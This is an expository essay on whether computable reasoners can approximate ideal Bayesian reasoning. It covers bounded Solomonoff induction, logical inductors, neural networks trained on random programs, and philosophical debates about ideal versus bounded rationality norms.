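A reasoner who can take about N² steps to predict the Nth bit should assign probability 1/3 to a 1 at even positions. At odd positions the probability should be 4/9, which is the chance that two tosses of this coin differ.

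Bit 7 depends on whether f(7) and f(1000) differ. A program has 49 steps to forecast it, but calculating f(7) takes 128. By bit 1,000, which is f(1000) itself, the program has a million steps and can calculate f(7), but calculating f(1000) would take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, so the right forecast is still 1/3.

The method, however, selects programs that get every bit right. If f(7) is 0, bits 7 and 1,000 must be the same, so a program that guesses differently at the two positions must get one of them wrong. Suppose a program guessed 1 for bit 7 with probability 4/9. If it copies that guess at bit 1,000, it gets both bits right with probability 4/9 when they are 1s and 5/9 when they are 0s. If it instead makes a fresh guess, choosing 1 with the correct probability of 1/3, those probabilities fall to 4/27 and 10/27 respectively. Programs that copy therefore survive much more often. If f(7) is 1, the bits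 must differ, and programs that reverse their old guess survive. The method's forecasts for bits 10, 100, 1,000 and so on therefore switch between 4/9 and 5/9 and never approach 1/3.

Learning that f(7) is 0 is a reason to lower the earlier forecast for bit 7 from 4/9 to 1/3. The method cannot revise an old forecast, so it favours programs that change a new forecast to match the old one. This design, which judges programs by their whole record, fails only when the reasoner can work out more later than she could earlier. It does no harm to an ideal reasoner, because all her forecasts rest on the same complete knowledge of logic.

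In the discussion of his first post, Garrabrant said he had not written up a formal proof of the failure. He believed any method that favours simple programs and scores programs by their correct answers would fail similarly. A later post, *fixing resource bounded solomonoff induction draft*, proposed judging programs on only a very sparse set of bits, but its author reported an error in it.

A different method did learn such frequencies. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) uses a series of enormous powers of 3 as its test case. The first is 27, the second is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion, and the third is a tower of exponents with about 7.6 trillion 3s in it. We will probably never know the third number's first digit. Benford's law, which the ordinary powers of 3 obey, gives a probability of log₁₀ 2, or about 0.301, that it is a 1.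 A method passes the test if the probability it assigns to a first digit of 1 approaches this value as the series continues.

Their algorithm compares a sentence with simple classes of similar sentences. It chooses a probability close to the observed frequency of truth in one of these classes, such that no simple way of narrowing the class would show the probability to be badly wrong. It passes the test, assuming no quickly computable pattern predicts the digits. The paper left open whether a method could pass the test and also settle on coherent probabilities for sentences that are neither provable nor refutable.

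### A market in sentences

*Logical Induction* combines both kinds of success in one method. Its central idea is to weaken the betting argument by requiring a reasoner to be safe only from bookmakers whose strategies an efficient program could calculate.

On day n, the reasoner will buy or sell a share in any sentence φ at a price equal to her probability for it, Pₙ(φ). The share is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. A theorem prover derives theorems from some axioms, such as those of arithmetic. By day n it has produced a finite set of theorems, Dₙ, which might contain every sentence with a proof of at most n characters.

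A *trader* is a program that each day produces a strategy for buying and selling shares at whatever prices the reasoner announces. It is efficient if the time it takes to produce its strategy for day n is at most some fixed power of n. Its orders must also vary continuously with the prices, so that a tiny change in price can't turn a large purchase into a large sale.

We need to value a trader's holdings before the theorem prover has settled every sentence, so we consider every assignment of true or false to the sentences that fits Dₙ and the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Each assignment gives the holdings a plausible value. A trader *exploits* the prices if its plausible values, over all days and all such assignments, have a lower limit but no upper limit, so that it risks a finite amount and can make unlimited gains. A computable sequence of prices is a *logical inductor* if no efficient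 trader exploits it.

For example, if the reasoner priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one share a day and make 50 cents on each once the theorem was proved. A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose "φ or ψ" is a theorem but neither φ nor ψ is provable. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5. Once the theorem prover produces "φ or ψ", the twenty shares are together worth at least $10 under every remaining assignment of truth values.

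### How the algorithm sets its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for any theorem prover of this kind there is a computable logical inductor. Their algorithm has three parts.

The first part of the algorithm lists the efficient traders, which is possible even though no program can list all and only the computable priors. It pairs every program with every possible time limit, and a program that overruns its limit makes no trade that day.

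The second part combines the traders into a single firm, adding one more each day. The firm includes a version of each trader with a budget of $1, another with $2, and so on. It scales down each version's trades so that its losses can't exceed its budget. The version of the kth trader with a budget of b dollars gets a weight of 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ, so their combined losses can never exceed $2.

The third part looks for prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing. Suppose the firm has two traders and trades in one sentence. At price p, the first trader buys 0.7 − p shares and the second buys 3 × (0.3 − p), where a negative number means a sale. At 40 cents, the first buys 0.3 of a share and the second sells 0.3, so the firm's net trade is zero. If the sentence turns out to be true, the first trader gains 18 cents and the second loses the same amount. A trader that keeps losing eventually exhausts its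 budget and stops affecting the price.

To price many sentences, the algorithm relies on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, by which any continuous map from a cube to itself leaves at least one point in place. Here, each point of the cube is a list of prices between 0 and 1. The map raises the price of whatever the firm wants to buy and lowers the price of whatever it wants to sell, within those limits. At a point that doesn't move, the firm buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't make a profit. The algorithm tries lists of fractions until it finds one close enough to such a point that the firm's gain on day n is at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whichever sentences are true.

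The firm's gains over all days therefore total less than $1. If some efficient trader exploited the prices, a version of it with a large enough budget would too. The firm would then make unlimited gains, because it holds a fixed share of that version and its other losses are limited. This contradicts the $1 limit, so no efficient trader exploits the prices.

Continuity also blocks a version of the diagonal argument. A sentence can be written that is true if and only if its own price today is below 50 cents. If traders could buy at any price below 50 cents and sell at any price of 50 cents or more, no price would balance their orders. Because their orders must change gradually with the price, some price near 50 cents balances them. A reflective oracle avoids a similar contradiction by answering at random.

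### What logical inductors learn

The proof of each main theorem describes a trader that would make unlimited gains if the theorem were false. For example, the price of every sentence φ converges to a limit, P∞(φ), because otherwise a trader could keep buying the sentence when it was cheap and selling it when it was expensive.

The limiting prices P∞ are coherent. They give probability 1 to every theorem and 0 to every refutable sentence, and they obey the probability axioms. They also dominate the universal prior M. If we add symbols to the language for the bits of an unknown sequence, and the axioms don't mention those symbols, there is a positive number C such that P∞(x) ≥ C × M(x) for every finite string x.

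*Timely learning* concerns prices on particular days. Suppose that an efficient program can write down an endless list of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, although proving them may take far longer. Then

Pₙ(φₙ) → 1 as n → ∞.

For example, suppose that a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this for all inputs at once. For each input n, running the program would prove that its output is 0, 1 or 2. The nth such proof might not appear until day 2ⁿ or much later, but for all large enough n, a logical inductor assigns the nth claim a probability near 1 by day n. If it didn't, a trader could keep buying these claims cheaply and profit when the proofs appeared. The prices of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" must also add up to nearly 1, even while the inductor can't predict which is true.

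If no quickly computable pattern distinguishes the true sentences on a list from the false ones, the prices approach the fraction that are true. For example, a logical inductor eventually assigns a probability of about 10 per cent to each claim that a particular remote digit of π is a 7, if such digits are hard to predict. It also avoids the problem with the Solomonoff-style method, because it can revise the price of an old sentence as it learns more.

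*Calibration* concerns lists of sentences that are each provable or refutable. Suppose that, often enough, the inductor gives the nth sentence on such a list a probability between 75 and 85 per cent on day n. If the proportion of these sentences that are true converges, its limit is between 75 and 85 per cent. If it doesn't converge, it still returns to that range, or as close to it as we like, infinitely often.

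This second case can look like bad calibration. Garrabrant and colleagues describe sentences in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Each group has its own remote digit of π, and its sentences are all true if that digit is even and all false if it is odd. Someone who can't predict the digits should give each sentence a probability of 50 per cent. But the last group always makes up about 90 per cent of the sentences so far, so the proportion that are true may be over 90 per cent after one group and below 10 per cent after a later one.

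The theorem also requires the price ranges to have blurred boundaries, so that a sentence priced near the edge of a range counts only in part. If the boundary at 50 cents were sharp, sentences that are true if and only if their own price is below 50 cents would bring back Dawid's construction, because every such sentence priced below 50 cents would be true.

### What the criterion leaves open

These theorems concern two different things, and only one of them is computable.

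| Property | Which prices have it | Can an algorithm calculate those prices? |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence, certainty of all theorems, dominance over the universal prior | The limiting prices | No |
| Timely learning, calibration | The price of the nth sentence on day n, in the long run | Yes |

The limiting prices are coherent and give every theorem probability 1, so by the impossibility proof for arithmetic they are uncomputable. The prices on any given day are computable, so by the same proof they are either incoherent or fail to give some theorem probability 1. A defender therefore can't claim that a logical inductor someone actually runs dominates the universal prior, though she can fairly claim that it learns in a timely way. Solomonoff's defenders couldn't claim that much for their approximations.

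But even timely learning doesn't constrain the prices on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if we change a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days, however badly, the result is still a logical inductor. A logical inductor could price every sentence at zero on day 23, including "1 + 1 = 2". So no finite record of someone's opinions can show that she has violated the criterion.

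A user also can't calculate how long to wait for a theorem's price to get close to 1. Suppose a program could find, for any sentence and any margin, a day after which the price stays within that margin of 1 if the sentence is a theorem. We could then decide whether any sentence is a theorem by searching both for a proof and for a later day on which the price falls outside the margin, using smaller and smaller margins. One search must succeed, because a sentence that isn't a theorem has a limiting price below 1. But no algorithm can decide whether every sentence of arithmetic is a theorem, so no such program exists.

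The algorithm is also far too slow to use, since it finds its prices by trying one list of fractions after another. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They add that it can't choose which questions to think about, as anyone with limited time must. Quicker versions are possible if we consider only faster traders, but they learn fewer patterns, and someone has to choose the traders' time limit.

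Two logical inductors for the same axioms can list the traders in different orders, and their prices may differ for an arbitrarily long time. In the limit, they agree on every sentence that the axioms prove or refute. For other sentences, the theorems guarantee that the limiting price is strictly between 0 and 1, but don't determine its value. Both inductors dominate the universal prior, but this doesn't make either absolutely continuous with respect to the other, so it doesn't guarantee that they will merge.

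Even in the limit, a computable reasoner has to give up part of one plausible ideal. Gaifman suggested in 1964 that as a reasoner checks more and more instances of a true generalisation, her probability for it should approach 1. A logical inductor violates this condition. If every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes but the axioms don't prove it, the inductor will become certain of each instance, but its probability for the generalisation will converge to a value below 1. Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed in 2013 that no algorithm's probabilities can converge to a distribution that is coherent and satisfies Gaifman's condition, although an uncomputable distribution can have both properties.

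How a logical inductor revises its opinions is also hard to interpret. Conditionalisation explains each change by what the reasoner has just learned, but a logical inductor's prices change because a search has found a new balance among thousands of traders. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, concede that this mechanism is "not very transparent" and that a more principled account of single updates may exist.

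Later work has extended the approach from belief to choice. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer consider an agent that faces an endless series of decisions, some of which depend on calculations it has no time to finish. Roughly, the agent is rational if it keeps testing every efficiently computable hypothesis about how to earn rewards and follows those that yield the rewards they predict. Such an agent learns to value a bet on a remote digit of π as if the digit were random, but this guarantee, too, concerns the long run and doesn't determine how the agent should choose today.

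## Is a closer approximation to the ideal a better one?

People who accept that nobody can carry out an uncomputable method often defend it as an ideal to approximate. Sterkenburg quotes Solomonoff, who wrote in 1997 that algorithmic probability, the probability given by a universal prior, can serve as "a kind of 'gold standard' for induction systems". On this view, a computable predictor improves as it gets closer to the universal prior, although it never reaches it.

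The defence makes three claims: computable approximations to the ideal exist, we can measure how close they are, and a closer one is better. Each needs its own argument, because an ideal can have approximations that nobody can rank by closeness, and even when we can rank them, the closer one may not be better.

### Limiting the programs

The simplest way to make the universal prior computable is to limit the programs that contribute to it. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, set a maximum program length L, number of steps s and output length n. In the terms used here, a string x of at most n bits then gets the probability

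M(x; s, L, n) is the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all minimal programs p for x that have at most L bits and print x within s steps.

A machine can calculate this in finitely many steps, and the result rises towards M(x) as the limits rise.

The forecasts are less orderly. The table shows how they change for the earlier toy machine as the limit on program length rises, with every program given enough time to finish its work. The machine's programs print endless 1s (input 0), print alternating digits (10), print 11 and stop (110), or copy the rest of their input (111).

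| Longest program allowed | Probability of 11 | Probability of 111 | Forecast of a 1 after 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.000 |
| 3 bits | 5/8 | 1/2 | 0.800 |
| 5 bits | 21/32 | 1/2 | 0.762 |
| 6 bits or more | 21/32 | 33/64 | 0.786 |

Raising the limit from 3 bits to 5 makes the probability of 11 exactly right, but it makes the forecast worse, which goes from 0.014 too high to 0.024 too low. Forecasts from a universal prior are only limit-computable, so we can't rule out such a setback at any stage.

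We can measure these errors only because we know everything the toy machine can do. For a universal machine, M is semi-computable but not computable, so no algorithm can calculate how far the bounded prior, or any other computable approximation, falls short of it.

### Training networks on random programs

Running a huge number of programs before every forecast is also slow. Grau-Moya and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tried to do most of this computation in advance. They generated random programs, ran them, and trained neural networks to predict each symbol of the output from the symbols before it. The normalised bounded prior gives the forecasts with the lowest average logarithmic loss on such data. A network would therefore reproduce the bounded prior without running any programs if it could represent these forecasts and its training found them, but the researchers call these conditions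 unrealistic.

Their programs used a language with seven instructions and an output alphabet of 17 symbols. Each program ran for up to 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and printed at most 256 symbols. The team trained five types of network, each in three sizes. The types included LSTMs, which read a sequence while updating an internal memory, and Transformers, which can look back at any earlier symbol.

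For comparison, they also used a simpler source of data, in which the chance of the next bit depends on a varying number of the bits just before it. An algorithm can calculate the exact Bayesian forecasts for this source, and the largest Transformers and LSTMs matched them. On sequences four times as long as those in training, the LSTMs still did well but the Transformers did not.

The random programs had no exact answer to compare with, so the team shortened each program by removing redundant instructions and used the shortened program's prior probability to calculate an upper limit on the ideal's loss. Every network had a lower loss than this limit, and larger networks did better. That is an achievement, since the networks never saw the programs. They learned many patterns, but the limit is loose, so a network could beat it and still be far from the universal prior. Grau-Moya and colleagues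 say they can't guarantee that the networks mimic the prior's universality. By Putnam's argument, no fixed computable predictor has that universality.

Transformers trained on random programs also became slightly more accurate on a set of 15 other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings.

Later work has mostly developed the theory. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proposes a reasoner that starts with a prior over universal priors and learns which suits the data, but concedes that this reasoner is as uncomputable as Solomonoff's. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) ask how much harm a small error in training can do.

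### Can any predictor count as an approximation?

Sterkenburg's observation that any computable predictor approximates some machine's universal prior, under suitable limits, also counts against the gold standard. Even the fair-coin prior qualifies. Given a universal machine U, we can define a machine V that copies the rest of its input if the first bit is 0. If the first bit is 1, V waits a million steps and then treats the rest of its input as U would.

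V is universal because it can run any of U's programs after the delay. If we limit its programs to 1,001 bits and 100,000 steps, only the copying programs have time to print anything, so every string of n bits, up to 1,000, gets probability 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾. After normalisation, every forecast is one half. The fair-coin prior is therefore a bounded version of V's universal prior for a thousand bits. The same result holds for any other computable prior if we replace the copying part with a machine that samples from that prior.

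Raising V's limits would eventually bring in U's programs, so a defender can argue that the coin is only an early stage on the way to something better. But a different machine could have a longer delay. Whatever stage a predictor has reached, some choice of machine makes it an approximation to a universal prior.

Sterkenburg uses this point against the claim that research in machine learning is approaching Solomonoff's ideal. For example, Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that one could see the ability of large language models to learn from examples in their input as a sign that they roughly approximate Solomonoff's method. If every computable predictor counts as such an approximation, we learn little about what these models do by calling them one. We would learn more from knowing which patterns they favour, and on what kinds of data this helps or hurts their predictions.

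He also thinks that "approximate the universal prior" is very weak advice. It leaves open which of the infinitely many universal priors to approach and which approximations will work better in the short run. He argues that it amounts to little more than advice to include as many hypotheses as possible.

### Fixing a natural machine

The best reply is to choose the machine before judging closeness. V looks contrived, and relative to a natural machine the fair-coin prior will be a poor approximation because it ignores many patterns with short programs.

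Li and Teng use a measure that makes this precise. Let ξ be the mixture of all computable priors, weighted by the lengths of their shortest programs on the chosen machine. If ρ is another predictor, its distance from ξ over n bits is the extra logarithmic loss it should expect on data drawn from ξ:

D(ξ, ρ) = the average, over n-bit strings x drawn from ξ, of log₂ ξ(x) − log₂ ρ(x).

A distance of zero means that the predictors agree on every n-bit string to which ξ assigns a positive probability. Once we fix the machine and n, some predictors are closer than others, although nobody can calculate the distances exactly.

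But the reply needs an argument for the natural machine, and universality doesn't provide one. Sterkenburg points out that Solomonoff's theory supports all universal priors equally, because they all learn every computable pattern. Grau-Moya and colleagues produced 137 times as many interesting programs by changing the probabilities with which they chose instructions. They also proved that, under mild conditions, a prior based on such a changed distribution is still universal, so both distributions lead to a "gold standard" even though they favour very different programs.

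A predictor that is close to the ideal under one machine's weights can be far from it under another's. Suppose that translating programs between two machines changes their length by at most c bits. Li and Teng bound the average error of a predictor trained with one machine's weights and tested with the other's. Their bound multiplies the original distance by 4ᶜ, a factor of over a trillion when c = 20. The actual error may be much smaller, but a low error under the first machine's weights guarantees almost nothing about the error under the second's.

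So a defender who appeals to a natural machine must assume that its short programs describe the patterns we should expect. This is an assumption about the world, which may be reasonable for a particular subject.

### Close on average, far off on one pattern

Even with the machine fixed, how much a closer approximation helps depends on whether we care about average performance or performance on a particular pattern. Li and Teng prove that if D(ξ, ρ) is at most η, then replacing ξ with ρ adds at most 0.69 × η to the total squared error, averaged over sources using ξ's weights.

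An approximation can do far worse on a single pattern. Suppose a pattern has a weight of one in a million in ξ and begins with a string y that few other patterns share, so that ξ also gives y a probability of about one in a million. Let ρ match ξ except along this pattern, where it forecasts one half for each of the 10,000 bits after y. Each changed forecast adds at most one point of loss, and only if the data begin with y, so the expected extra loss is at most 10,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.01.

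ρ is very close to the ideal by this measure, but if the pattern is the true one, ρ forecasts one half 10,000 times in a row. The regret bound implies that ξ gives the actual next bit a probability of one half or less fewer than 20 times. For a pattern with weight w, the extra error can be on the order of η/w. Li and Teng report that they used AI tools to develop and draft their proofs, which they then checked and revised, but this construction is simple enough to check by hand.

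One suggestion is to train more on the patterns that matter. If a group of sources makes up a tenth of the training data, the distance of 0.01 contributes a multiple of 0.1 to the bound on the group's average error. If the group makes up a millionth, the distance contributes a multiple of 10,000. Someone then has to decide which patterns matter, and the ideal doesn't help with that decision either.

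Every computable predictor ρ also moves away from the ideal without limit as the data grow, as measured by D(ξ, ρ). Li and Teng prove that if D(ξ, ρ) stayed below some finite bound, ρ's total error would be finite on every computable source. The predictor would then learn every computable sequence, which no computable predictor can do.

### The second best

Economists have a general reason to doubt that getting closer to an ideal is always an improvement. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster's 1956 *theory of the second best* holds that when one condition for the best outcome can't be met, meeting more of the others may make things worse. For example, a monopoly that charges high prices sells too little. But if its factories pollute and nobody can tax the pollution, breaking it up may increase pollution enough to outweigh the benefit of lower prices.

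Errors in probabilistic reasoning can offset one another in the same way. Suppose 1 per cent of patients have a disease, and a positive test is 99 times as likely for a patient who has it as for one who doesn't. The odds of disease after a positive test are 1/99 × 99 = 1, so the probability is 50 per cent. A doctor believes that 10 per cent of patients have the disease and that a positive test is only 9 times as likely for those who do. Her odds are 1/9 × 9 = 1, so she also arrives at 50 per cent. If she corrects her first belief but not her second, her odds become 1/99 × 9 = 1/11, and her probability falls from the correct 50 per cent to about 8 per cent.

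A reasoner may fall short of the ideal because it must be computable. The restrictive rules discussed earlier, such as proposing only hypotheses that fit the data, do not limit what an ideal learner can learn, but they can reduce what a computable one can learn. A computable reasoner that adopts such a rule may therefore do worse, even though it resembles the ideal in one more respect.

### When reducing incoherence helps

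According to the theory of the second best, partial improvements can do harm, but they don't always. Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel have shown that some are safe. In *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions*, Staffel (2015) starts by complaining that the standard theory only classifies people as coherent or incoherent. If nobody is perfectly coherent, a useful theory needs to distinguish small failures from large ones.

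We can measure the incoherence of someone's probabilities by the loss that a bookmaker can guarantee she makes on bets of a limited size, or by the distance to the nearest coherent probabilities. Suppose her probabilities are 0.8 for rain and 0.4 for no rain. She will pay $1.20 for a pair of bets that together return $1 whatever happens, so she is certain to lose 20 cents. We can score her accuracy by squaring the gap between each probability and the truth (1 or 0) and adding the squares, so that lower scores are better. The table compares three ways she might reduce her incoherence.

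| Probabilities of rain and no rain | Guaranteed loss | Penalty if it rains | Penalty if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and 0.40 (original) | 20 cents | 0.200 | 1.000 |
| 0.75 and 0.35 | 10 cents | 0.185 | 0.985 |
| 0.70 and 0.30 | none | 0.180 | 0.980 |
| 0.60 and 0.40 | none | 0.320 | 0.720 |

The nearest coherent probabilities are 0.70 and 0.30. Even moving halfway there halves her guaranteed loss and improves her accuracy whatever the weather.

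The last row shows why the direction of the change matters. Lowering only her probability for rain makes her coherent, but less accurate if it rains. If the chance of rain is 80 per cent, this change raises her expected penalty from 0.36 to 0.40, whereas moving to the nearest coherent probabilities would reduce it to 0.34.

The guaranteed loss falls whichever coherent probabilities she moves towards. No set of bets can guarantee a loss to someone with coherent probabilities, and the loss from a fixed set of bets changes in proportion to how far she moves. Moving a tenth of the way therefore cuts the largest guaranteed loss by at least a tenth. To be sure of improving her accuracy as well, she needs to move towards the right coherent probabilities. According to Konek's summary in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, Staffel shows that some such move always brings both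 benefits, though he thinks Staffel's argument needs a small change.

These results establish that certain changes are improvements, but not that one person's probabilities are better than another's whenever the first person is less incoherent. The doctor, for instance, can be fully coherent both before and after the correction that makes her answer worse.

### Luck in the ranking

Babic, in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, finds the argument about betting losses compelling but objects to using degrees of incoherence to rank people's rationality. He argues that the ranking can depend on luck when people learn. In a simple example, a coin lands heads either 70 or 30 per cent of the time. Ines gives these hypotheses probabilities of 0.50 and 0.60, while Jonas gives them 0.65 and 0.50. Both give heads a probability of 0.5 on the next toss. After the toss, each applies Bayes's theorem, dividing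 by that 0.5. The table shows the sum of each person's two probabilities, which should be 1.

| | Before the toss | After heads | After tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 1.10 | 1.06 | 1.14 |
| Jonas | 1.15 | 1.21 | 1.09 |

Ines starts closer to coherence and stays closer if the coin lands heads. If it lands tails, Jonas ends up closer, although both have followed the same rule on the same evidence. Babic thinks this shouldn't change a judgement of who is more rational.

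Babic's objection depends on the rule for learning. De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, point out that conditionalisation isn't defined for people who start with incoherent probabilities. They extend a betting argument for conditionalisation to identify a property that everyone's updating plan should aim to have, whether or not they start out coherent. Babic also thinks the choice of rule needs more work. His objection counts against treating a person's degree of incoherence at one moment as a lasting measure of how well she reasons, but it doesn't undermine the weather example, in which the better probabilities are more accurate whatever happens.

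### The cost of getting close

An approximation is also supposed to be easier to calculate than the ideal. Even for ordinary finite problems, it often isn't.

A *Bayesian network* is a compact way to describe many uncertain facts. An arrow from one fact to another means that the probability of the second depends on the first, and a small table gives the probabilities. *Inference* means calculating the probability of one fact given others. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference is *NP-hard*, which means that a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method for exact inference exists.

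One such problem is finding out whether a formula with a hundred true-or-false variables can be true. We can represent each variable as a fair coin in a network and add a fact that holds exactly when the formula is true. The formula can be true if and only if this fact has a probability above zero, so exact inference would solve the problem.

Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximate inference is NP-hard too, for any fixed error below one half. Suppose that a fast method always gave conditional probabilities to within 0.4. We could use it on the same network:

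1. Estimate the probability that the first variable is true, given that the formula is true. If the estimate is at least one half, set the variable to true. Otherwise, set it to false.
2. Add this choice to the evidence and do the same for the next variable.
3. After a hundred estimates, check whether the chosen values make the formula true.

If the formula can be true, this procedure finds values for its variables that make it true. An estimate of at least one half means the correct probability is above zero, so the variable is true in some solution. A lower estimate means the correct probability is below 1, so the variable is false in some solution. The procedure would still solve the problem if every estimate were off by 0.4.

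The difficulty comes from the evidence. Without evidence, we could run the network at random 10,000 times and count how often a fact holds, which would usually give its probability to within 0.01. When there is evidence, we can use only the runs that match it. If the formula has just one solution, we should expect about one run in 2¹⁰⁰ to match.

Measuring incoherence is similarly hard. Someone who is certain that a formula is true is coherent if the formula can be true. She will pay $1 for a bet that pays $1 if the formula is true. Her guaranteed loss is $1 if the formula can't be true and nothing if it can, so anyone who could always estimate that loss to within 40 cents could find out whether the formula can be true. A person who wants to become more coherent may therefore be unable to work out how incoherent she is.

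These results concern the hardest cases, and many actual networks are easy. In 2011, Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij used this distinction to criticise the common claim in cognitive science that the brain can cope with intractable Bayesian problems because it only approximates the answers. They argued that approximation alone doesn't make such problems tractable, and that researchers need to identify restrictions on the problems that do. For example, if at most one path of arrows connects any two facts and each fact depends directly on only a few others, exact inference is fast, so a reasoner who faces only such networks has no need to approximate the ideal answer.

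## Should norms of rationality be limited to what can be computed?

If nobody can calculate the ideal answer, and sometimes nobody can get close to it in a reasonable time, perhaps we should change the norms. Many philosophers hold that "ought implies can", so that a person has to do only what she is able to do. Nobody has to lift a five-ton boulder with her hands. Applied to reasoning, the principle seems to release us from any norm that no algorithm can satisfy. Lopez-Wild argues along these lines:

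1. A norm of rationality applies to a reasoner only if she can satisfy it.
2. No physical reasoner can compute anything that a Turing machine can't.
3. No Turing machine can satisfy certain norms, such as the demand for coherent probabilities that give every theorem of arithmetic probability 1.
4. These norms therefore apply to no physical reasoner.

Lopez-Wild points out that the conclusion means only that nobody has to satisfy the norm, not that anybody has to violate it.

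The principle can also count against a theory rather than a norm. Many philosophers think that a rational person's confidence in an event should, in suitable circumstances, match the event's objective chance. *That Does Not Compute* (Belot 2023) considers theories on which chances depend on patterns of events, and counts it against such a theory if it implies that no computable reasoner could satisfy this norm.

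### What can a physical reasoner do?

The second premise follows from the *physical Church–Turing thesis*, which holds that no physical process can compute more than a Turing machine. Turing's own thesis concerned people who follow mechanical rules, so it doesn't rule out physical processes that compute more. Sterkenburg finds the claim that nature is computable hard to evaluate, but he thinks it plausible that the prediction methods people can develop are computable, which is all the argument requires.

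Random processes don't threaten the second premise. A series of radioactive decays may well be uncomputable, but nobody can use one to follow a particular uncomputable rule. Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro showed in 1956 that if a machine with a fair coin has a positive chance of printing one particular infinite sequence, an ordinary machine can print it too. However, some solutions to Einstein's equations of general relativity would let an observer receive, in a finite time by her own clock, a signal from a computer that had been running forever, which she could use to solve the halting problem. Nobody knows whether such places exist or whether anyone could use them, so the second premise is a plausible empirical hypothesis rather than a theorem.

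Whether the third premise is true depends on what we mean by "satisfy". Any given program either halts or doesn't, so one of two trivial programs, one that prints "yes" and one that prints "no", correctly answers whether it halts. For any finite list of questions, some program simply stores all the correct answers. A person forms only finitely many opinions in her life, so some program could have supplied the ideal opinion each time, to any precision she liked. Uncomputability rules out only a single program that gives the right answer in all of infinitely many cases.

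"Can" is ambiguous in the same way in everyday life. Someone who doesn't know the combination of a safe can open it in the sense that her fingers could enter the right numbers, but can't in the sense that she doesn't know which numbers to enter. Similarly, a reasoner can always match the ideal on a finite list of questions in the first sense, but often can't in the second, even if the answers are computable. The argument therefore works best against norms for general methods, and isn't by itself an excuse for any particular mistaken opinion.

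### Obligations and standards

The first premise is less secure for beliefs than for actions, because people don't choose their beliefs at will. *Why Ideal Epistemology?* (Carr 2022) gives the example of somatoparaphrenia, the delusion that one's own limb belongs to someone else. Patients who see proof that the limb is theirs invent elaborate stories about whose it is. In one sense they can't believe otherwise, yet their belief seems plainly irrational. So if "ought" implies "can" for beliefs, it must be in a sense of "can" that sets aside some incapacities.

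Carr explains this using a theory from the linguist Angelika Kratzer. On this theory, what someone ought to do depends on which circumstances we hold fixed and on a ranking of possibilities from best to worst. They ought to do whatever they do in all the best possibilities consistent with those circumstances.

Carr thinks that ideal and ordinary norms share one ranking of states of belief, but that ordinary norms hold some cognitive limits fixed and ideal norms hold none fixed. For comparison, suppose a library book is due in twenty minutes and the borrower is an hour away. She ought to return it on time, but given how far away she is, she ought to return it tomorrow and pay the fine. Both statements can be true, because they use the same library rules and differ only in whether they hold her location fixed. Similarly, we can say that a reasoner ought never to lose any evidence, and that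 if she has forgotten some, her probabilities ought to fit what she remembers.

On this account, the argument from "ought implies can" shows that uncomputable norms no longer apply once we hold the limits on computation fixed. These norms can still serve as a standard of evaluation, just as full marks on an exam can be the standard for students who will never get them. Carr goes further and insists that ideal norms are genuine norms that apply to humans, even though we fail to satisfy them.

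One objection is that the true ideal would then be to know everything, which nobody thinks rationality requires. Carr answers that we can't state such a norm acceptably. Suppose it is raining and you aren't sure that it is. A norm to believe every truth would require you to believe both that it is raining and that you aren't sure it is. If you obeyed, you would be sure it is raining, so your second belief would be false.

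### Which limits excuse a reasoner?

Carr's main defence of ideal theory is that the alternatives lack what she calls normative robustness. An evaluation is robust if it doesn't depend on a convention or an arbitrary choice of context. She argues that norms fitted to human limits fail this test because we have to choose which limits to hold fixed.

We usually excuse people for slow processing and limited memory, but not for delusional reasoning or an inflated opinion of their own driving, though these are cognitive limitations too. How common a limitation is doesn't explain the difference, since overconfidence is about as common as forgetfulness. Whether people can improve doesn't explain it either, since practice also improves memory and deduction. Carr concludes that wherever we draw the line between limitations we excuse and those we don't, we could have drawn it elsewhere.

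She also argues that the ranking itself is partly conventional. Suppose someone infers directly from the basic axioms of arithmetic that every whole number is a sum of four squares. The theorem does follow, so this inference can't lead from truth to falsehood, but most people would call it a lucky guess. Drawing on work by Sinan Dogramaci, Carr suggests that a community approves a small set of rules that its members can check, so that they can trust one another's conclusions, and that another set might have worked equally well. Our ordinary norms therefore forbid an inference that the ideal norms permit.

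Thorstad (2023), in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, replies that cognitive science already draws the line Carr is looking for. A reasoner's *cognitive architecture* consists of the features of her mind that stay constant over time and across tasks. It includes the capacity of her working memory but not the beliefs she currently holds there. Thorstad proposes holding the architecture fixed and evaluating everything else. Limited storage then excuses a person, but overconfidence doesn't, because the same architecture would let her reach a better opinion. He concedes that the line may be blurred, but so is the line between culpable and innocent ignorance, which most philosophers accept.

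He also does not think norms for limited reasoners must rest on convention. We can judge a way of thinking by how accurate its results are or how much good it does, without asking what a community has agreed to approve.

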